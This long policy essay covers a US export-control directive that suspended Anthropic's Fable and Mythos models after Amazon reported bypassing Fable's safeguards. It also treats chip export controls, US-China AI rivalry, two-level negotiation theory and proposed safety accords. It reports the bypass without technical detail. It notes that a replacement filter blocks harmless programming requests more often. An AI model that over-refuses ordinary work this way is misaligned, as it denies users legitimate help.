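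Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic were already bad. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A second dispute was over access to the earlier version of Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

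On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts differ about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by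 about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including Americans.

Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to reverse the order. Talks at the Commerce Department had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same abilities and whether his department had tested them to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

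### The reasons each side gave

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass gave access to something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Fortune (2026) noted that nobody had explained the evidence for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

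Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing a model for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but outsiders could repeat its test because the models are widely available.

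The government had a stronger argument than the report alone provided. Someone had bypassed the safeguards within days of the release, and those safeguards protected a model that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public. Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably find a universal bypass one day. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said of the company's warnings, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

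The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under it, a bypass would be scored on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon discovered would have scored very low on the first measure.

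Fear of the technology seems to have been a real motive for the order, even if hostility towards Anthropic made it harsher. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order, and officials said they had no plans to treat other models the same way. But two weeks later the government held back an OpenAI model, even though OpenAI's Sam Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit.

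The order also fits poorly with the theory that industry influence produces weak rules, because a call from one company, Amazon, led to the toughest restriction the United States had ever placed on a model. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models, and it is unclear whether he expected the government to act against only one.

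### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

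In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or if circumstances change, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

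A new filter now blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes work harder for the defenders Fable was supposed to help.

Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence through a different mechanism, then dropped it in exchange for commitments similar to those the order had left voluntary. One person told Axios that this was a "de-facto licensing regime". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that the government's unpredictability was bad for investors and did not improve security.

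### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners while officials worked out how to test such models. According to a source cited in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026), the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI complied and gave about 20 companies a preview on 26 June, but said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default".

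After the Commerce Department's AI centre ran more tests, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because its main rival had just lost its best models overnight.

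### Is remote use of a model an export?

Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never for anything as broad as a ban on all foreigners, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

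The legal difficulty is to say what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but they stay on the provider's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, not ordinary users.
- **The answers.** The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. If hacking tools are controlled, an answer that helps someone build one might count.
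- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted, and it is the hardest to fit into the law.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why export rules are a poor fit for access to a hosted model. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. A user who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, design or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

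The government could argue that a rival can collect enough of a model's replies to train a copy, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself complains about. The Harvard analysis counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. It also rejects the theory based on the models' answers in this case, because Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous output.

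The letter had other weaknesses. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, which does not explain a ban on users in Britain. The other, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the department had apparently never used it before. The control list also had no entry for model weights. The short-lived 2025 rule on closed weights would have created one, but the department had rescinded it.

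In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote use, though legislatures sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called it "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Fable's output is protected information. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling less likely. The next commerce secretary who wants to impose similar controls will therefore face much the same legal uncertainty.

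### Foreign reactions

Foreign competitors used the shutdown in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say none of this was a coincidence. The advertising was surely a response to the shutdown, but training a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can hardly have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2.

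Some European lawmakers, including members of the European Parliament, called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and called for the EU to develop its own AI. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor that sells software that works with open-weight models, recommended that customers use such models to control their own fate.

There is much less evidence that customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser report figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. But the figures were published on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise must have come before the order. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who can switch models easily, unlike a bank with a long contract.

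Companies that did switch mainly wanted to save money. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) gives the example of Lindy, an American startup that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had chosen Qwen as a base for national models in 2025. The order gave governments a better reason to want a second supplier, but any effect on their purchases would take years to show up.

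### What the chip controls cover

The chip controls began in October 2022, under President Biden. They require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and for much of the equipment needed to make them. The main test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

- Nvidia's H100: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Nvidia's H20, made for China: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400
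- threshold: 4,800

At first the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China the otherwise powerful A800 and H800. The government closed this loophole a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 |
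| October 2023 | Connection speed no longer mattered | Nvidia sold the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory and more equipment | China restricted exports of some minerals |
| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on chip exports | The Trump administration rescinded them in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The administration agreed to allow sales again in July |
| December 2025 | Trump agreed to sales of the H200, with 25% going to the US government | Beijing discouraged purchases |
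| November 2026 | Controls on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Too early to tell |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing speed, so it scores more than three times the original threshold. In little more than three years, the United States went from banning such chips to taking a share of the revenue from them. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it hard to understand how the same administration could favour selling advanced chips to China and also ban Britons from using Fable.

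The rule of 16 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) says that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule took effect at once but gives companies with sales already under way 90 days to get a licence.

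This rule looks legally safer than the Fable order because it attaches conditions to the sale of a physical chip, but it will be harder to enforce. A Chinese company can rent chips through a subsidiary or a friendly intermediary, and the data centre operator that has to check the customer's identity also makes money from the rental.

### Nvidia's influence on the rules

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes revenue from Huawei, their main domestic supplier. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made this argument to Trump in person. He met Trump in July 2025, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would license H20 sales again. They met again in early December, and Trump approved H200 sales less than a week later.

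That same month Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia had lobbied hard against it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which would have gained priority access to chips, supported it.

Given the timing, Nvidia probably had influence, but Trump also wanted a truce in the trade war. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a deal to obtain Chinese rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's argument was probably most persuasive when it suited the negotiations. The company failed to prevent the controls of 2022 and 2023 or the H20 restriction of April 2025, each of which cost it sales. Its federal lobbying budget was modest, so Huang's access to the president probably helped the company more than its lobbyists did.

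### What is known about the Huang affair

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had been investigating his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. She is Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) notes that the Associated Press could not independently confirm the press reports of an affair.

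US authorities suspect that she worked for China's government, but this has not been established. They also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion of deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have reached China. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that it takes export law seriously. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, but on 16 November it referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". There is no public evidence that the relationship changed a US export decision.

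Officials also disagree about whether the government acted soon enough. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. If Trump is right, the restriction was delayed for diplomatic reasons, and the delay may have had nothing to do with Nvidia's lobbying.

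The new chip rule came four days after the resignation, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Officials can't have written its 132 pages in four days, so the scandal more likely hastened a rule they were already preparing.

### Did the chip controls slow China down?

Some of the best evidence that the chip restrictions constrained Chinese companies comes from the companies themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which they would have less reason to do if they could get enough good chips at home.

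Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired because the chip shortage forced Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. They point out that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were getting stricter, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to get around the first version of the rules.

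A short lag is also compatible with a severe shortage of chips. Suppose a Chinese developer has a quarter of the computing power that an American rival used to train a model. It can match that model once better methods have cut the computation needed by a factor of four:

months to catch up = 12 × log(4) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

If the requirement falls threefold a year, catching up takes 15 months. If it falls tenfold, catching up takes seven months, and if it falls 60-fold, as MIRI estimates for developers who are catching up, it takes four. Britain's AI Security Institute measured lags of four to eight months, so Chinese developers could be very short of chips and still be that close behind. However, the faster methods improve, the less a chip shortage delays those developers.

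Chips also limit how many copies of a model a company can run, and so how many customers or AI agents it can serve. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter is weak evidence of Chinese companies' capacity, since anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, including American companies with plenty of Nvidia chips. A chip shortage in China also gives companies there a reason to publish weights and let others run their models, so the chip controls may have helped spread open-weight models, which are the hardest kind to control.

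Beijing's reaction to the H200 is the clearest sign of a push for self-sufficiency. Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the chip, which was better than anything they could get at home, so that they would buy Chinese chips instead. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. But China may equally be accepting slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. It had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from that industry.

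Restrictions on chips encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but restrictions on equipment limit how many chips Huawei can supply. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and an American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Selling the H200 to China relieves the shortage, but Beijing still wants independence, so the equipment controls are probably more important to keep than the chip controls.

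## How do domestic politics and international rivalry reinforce each other?

A government that negotiates limits on AI with a rival also has to satisfy people at home, and the domestic and international negotiations affect each other. Opponents of regulation in Washington cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate. Supporters of limits in Beijing then have to explain why China should hold back while American officials talk about winning.

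### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. Each side has a "win-set", Putnam's term for the set of agreements that people at home would approve. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

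Suppose two states are negotiating how strictly to limit frontier models, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (strict licensing). State A's legislature would accept anything up to 6, and state B demands at least 4.

| A's legislature accepts up to | B demands at least | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 4 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | None |

If AI companies lobby state A's legislature into lowering the strictest limit it will accept from 6 to 3, no deal remains possible, even though neither state has become more hostile and A's negotiator may still want one.

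The middle row illustrates Putnam's other point, that a tight constraint at home can help a negotiator get better terms. If A's ceiling is 6, B can hold out for 6, but if it is 4.5, A's negotiator can truthfully reply that nothing stricter would pass. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A company that wants a weak agreement therefore gains by lowering the ceiling a little, but if it misjudges B's minimum and the ceiling falls below it, there will be no agreement.

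Putnam counted any approval that an agreement needs in practice as ratification, not just a vote. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. By that definition, Chinese leaders also have to negotiate at home, with ministries and state investors. Negotiators may also drop a proposal because they expect people at home to reject it, so lobbying can succeed without a recorded vote.

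A state can also break an agreement without meaning to. Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, from "involuntary defection", when a leader makes a promise and cannot get it approved. In the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused. China has reason to worry about this, because an AI treaty would need 67 votes in the US Senate. A president could use an executive order instead, but a successor could cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

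Putnam's basic model assumes that negotiators have no preferences of their own, but Trump does. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The same article cites polling in which about eight in ten Americans wanted more AI regulation. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that month that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (*Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). His statement falls far short of a vote for a treaty, but it suggests that the Senate may accept stricter limits than the president would.

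Foreign pressure can also help people who already want a policy. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, let other governments push him into a budget stimulus that he privately favoured but probably could not have passed alone. Putnam found that each major concession at Bonn had domestic supporters who had been losing the argument before the summit.

The reverse seems to have happened with AI. In 2025, while the policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, the White House published a plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is what Putnam's model would predict, because talk that wins votes at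 home can shrink the other government's win-set.

### Who has argued that China will not regulate?

Opponents of regulation argue that China will not restrain its AI developers, so restraining American ones would give China the lead. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies began using those fears to argue against regulation soon afterwards.

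| Date | Who used the argument | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate | Restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2023 | Marc Andreessen, in an essay | AI safety regulation in general |
| 2024 | A campaign website funded by Andreessen Horowitz | California's SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | David Sacks, after DeepSeek released its R1 model | Biden's executive order on AI |
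| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments to the White House | Copyright limits on training data, among other rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | Separate state AI laws |

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute warned in *US-China AI Race* (2023) that industry and national security figures were increasingly using the race with China to resist rules on competition and privacy. The institute is a critic of large technology companies, but its observation predates most of the AI bills that opponents later used this argument against.

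In May 2026, Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for calling off the order on testing, and in September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned in June that overregulation could cost the United States its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

People also use the rivalry to support contradictory policies. Anthropic cites it to argue for restricting chip sales to China, while Nvidia cites it to argue for allowing them. Scale AI, which supplies data and software to the armed forces, cited it when asking for more military spending on AI. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer, which discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. The companies' arguments may still be right even if they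 are self-serving.

### What China's own rules show

China has more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, who considers them the most burdensome in the world over the past four years. In the same period, Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed China's mandatory filing by the end of 2025. They conclude that an industry can move fast even with review before release, and that the United States would not be the only country constraining its AI industry if it regulated.

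The rules did hold back some Chinese companies. Sheehan reports that some waited months for approval at first, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He gives more weight to capital, researchers and computing power in explaining how China caught up, and doesn't claim that regulation helped. Graylin and Rosenwasser also concede that heavy rules can slow an industry and protect established companies, citing Europe as the example. China's record shows that a country can regulate heavily and still compete, but China might have caught up sooner with lighter rules.

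The best reply to Graylin and Rosenwasser is that China mostly regulates models' outputs rather than their capabilities. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards issued in the name of "AI safety" that match the Communist Party's system of information control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds that Chinese regulators have the authority and capacity to require tests for catastrophic risks, but have yet to copy the rules that California, New York and the EU use to require them in various forms. China's content rules would not make Chinese developers give up a dangerous capability if the United States gave it up.

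This reply works against limits on capability, but most American proposals are for testing, audits and disclosure. These impose costs and delays, as China's rules do, without capping what a model can do. Sacks's own estimate of the lead shows how much the difference matters:

- A 30-day review takes one month from a lead of six to nine months, or 11% to 17%. The lead shrinks by that month once, not again with every model, because developers can work on the next model during the review.
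- A 90-day review takes a third to a half of the lead.
- A cap that held American developers at their present level, while China's carried on, would use up the whole lead in six to nine months.

So the China argument is weak against a short review, stronger against a long one and strongest against a cap that binds only one country. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, once said they could not slow down because China would not, and that this argument "collapsed" when Amodei endorsed mandatory testing in June. But Amodei did not endorse a halt, so he could still hold his earlier view.

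The less Chinese developers depend on American models, the faster the United States would lose its lead if it capped only its own developers. Some people think regulating American developers would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends closely on American progress. Distillation makes this partly plausible, since Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from, but their progress doesn't depend entirely on American models if they also improve their own methods.

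China may also be moving towards rules on dangerous capabilities. Its AI Safety Governance Framework began in 2024 as a "toolbox" of principles without legal force, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposed keeping such material out of training data, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. A third version, published in September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). In November, officials said they were preparing safety standards covering development through deployment, but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If those standards include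 binding tests for dangerous abilities, the best reply to Graylin and Rosenwasser will be much weaker.

### Threats to leave

Governments also compete for companies and investment, which can weaken their rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product costs a company less than leaving a market, so the threat is more believable.

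FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches, and a third reported removing features to comply with rules. Companies have an interest in reporting such problems. The figures also combine the EU with Britain, which has no AI act, so they do not measure the effect of the EU's law.

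### When strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread, because companies want access to large markets. A company will sell one version everywhere if keeping a second, less regulated version would cost more than it saves. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards, or the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU.

The effect is weaker where a company can easily treat customers differently by country. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 popular websites and found that they made about half as many connections to tracking services when visited from Germany or Spain as from outside the EU. Only 28% displayed cookie banners in every country. The provider of a hosted AI model could similarly label its output only for European users. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are harder to confine to one market, because a developer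 that has tested a model for Europe knows the results everywhere. Rules on models are therefore likely to spread more easily than rules on how people use them.

So far there is only modest evidence that the EU's AI Act has changed companies elsewhere. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures are based outside the EU. But that is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the 2,973 studied, because only 13% of the sample had any AI governance framework and 53% of those cited the Act. Many of the 96 may be legally required to comply, since the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU.

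Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had followed it most clearly, while Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. Canada's bill has since died, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*. South Korea adopted some of the EU's vocabulary but set a maximum fine of 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU's fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. CEPA attributes the low uptake to the Act's complexity and upfront costs. The EU's recent delays probably also discourage other governments from copying it. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warned that deregulation would damage the EU's credibility as a model for others.

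California has had more success. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to match. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois used the same compute and $500 million revenue thresholds for the heaviest duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts are considering similar bills. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

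But California's example also lowered standards, because New York weakened its bill to match. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It also found that the bills that became law were those closest to what companies already did. Some of the similarity between governments' rules may therefore come from copying the same companies rather than each other.

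### The Montreal Protocol and the companies that changed sides

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of an industry coming to support a treaty limiting its own product. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Producers and users, including DuPont, the largest producer, formed an alliance to resist further rules. In 1986 both the alliance and DuPont publicly supported international limits.

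Several things had changed. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. American companies expected stricter rules at home and wanted their European competitors to face them too. DuPont also believed it could make substitutes, but these would cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. Domestic regulation, or the expectation of it, had given companies a reason to want a treaty, and so raised the domestic ceiling described in the earlier example.

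AI companies could follow the same path. A developer that has to pay for audits in Illinois has a reason to want foreign competitors audited as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries, and notes that AI moves faster and brings more immediate competitive gains. Other differences also matter:

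| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the harm | Growing before 1987, firm soon afterwards | Partial, especially about loss of control |
| Substitutes | Other chemicals could do the same work | Available for some abilities but not others |
| Share of the producers' business | A few per cent of DuPont's sales | Nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Number of leading producers | Small | Small |
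| Military value | Little | Potentially great |
| Trade measures | Members restricted trade with outsiders | Practical for chips and hosted models, not for downloads |

Researchers confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, so AI negotiators may not need complete proof of harm. They would find it harder to reach agreement without substitutes for the models they want to restrict. Most customers would accept a model that refuses to help design a pathogen in place of one that doesn't, but a model that cannot find flaws in software is a poor substitute for one that can, because customers are paying for that ability.

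The Montreal Protocol's trade measures made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs, and later some products containing them, from countries that had not joined, so an outsider lost much of its market. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal for AI, in which an international body would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

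Such a rule might persuade a country to join a treaty if it depends on foreign chips or hosted models. It would have less effect on China, which already faces American chip controls even though it hasn't refused any treaty. The threat of losing chips can persuade China to join only if joining would get it more chips, but the United States restricts them partly to keep China behind.

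## Which limits might work despite these obstacles?

Most limits specialists now propose are modest. Some would cover only the most serious dangers, and others would apply only to companies that build frontier models. Separate proposals are meant to reduce the harm dangerous models can do, on the assumption that such models will spread.

### A US-China accord on the gravest risks

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks. According to the GCSP, the compact would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Its principal author, Sundeep Waslekar, does not want it to become a route to centralised global regulation.

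The accord would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations whose abilities went well beyond those of earlier models. Testers would check each one for the four dangers before release. Governments could keep some tests secret, and scientists could standardise others for international use. Developers would have about 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as the theft of model weights or an autonomous cyberattack that caused harm.

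It matters where in that band the threshold falls. By the earlier calculation, a run of 10^26 operations occupies 32,000 chips for 90 days, so a run of 10^27 needs 320,000 chips and about 450 megawatts. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it takes this long to fall tenfold:

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

An ability that takes 10^27 operations today would therefore stay above the lower threshold for about two years but fall below the upper one almost immediately.

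Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining (the long initial run) made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely more on post-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives a similar warning about models that improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. The compact's second condition, about what a model can do, would therefore matter more each year, and the two governments would have to trust each other's test results.

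Washington and Beijing might accept such an accord partly because it restricts them so little. Testing before public release does not affect a model that an army or intelligence agency keeps to itself. The accord's value depends on whether it would expand. The GCSP argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures and grew. The commitments made at the AI summits shrank instead, from a promise of common thresholds in Seoul to a text without any in Paris.

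Koonin would instead ban particular uses. His candidates are the design of biological or chemical weapons, weapons that kill with no real human supervision, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear forces. His model is the screening of DNA orders. Screening works, though imperfectly, because a person who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain the DNA. An attack on a nuclear command system has no comparable step at which an outsider could intervene, so a ban on it would depend mostly on deterrence.

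### Cooperation against terrorists and criminals

The two governments could also cooperate to stop others from misusing AI, without limiting each other's programmes. Chan suggests common rules on what models must refuse to help with, shared information about people who try to misuse them, and a hotline. The information could include example prompts, patterns of behaviour and suspected groups. The hotline would be useful if, for example, a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

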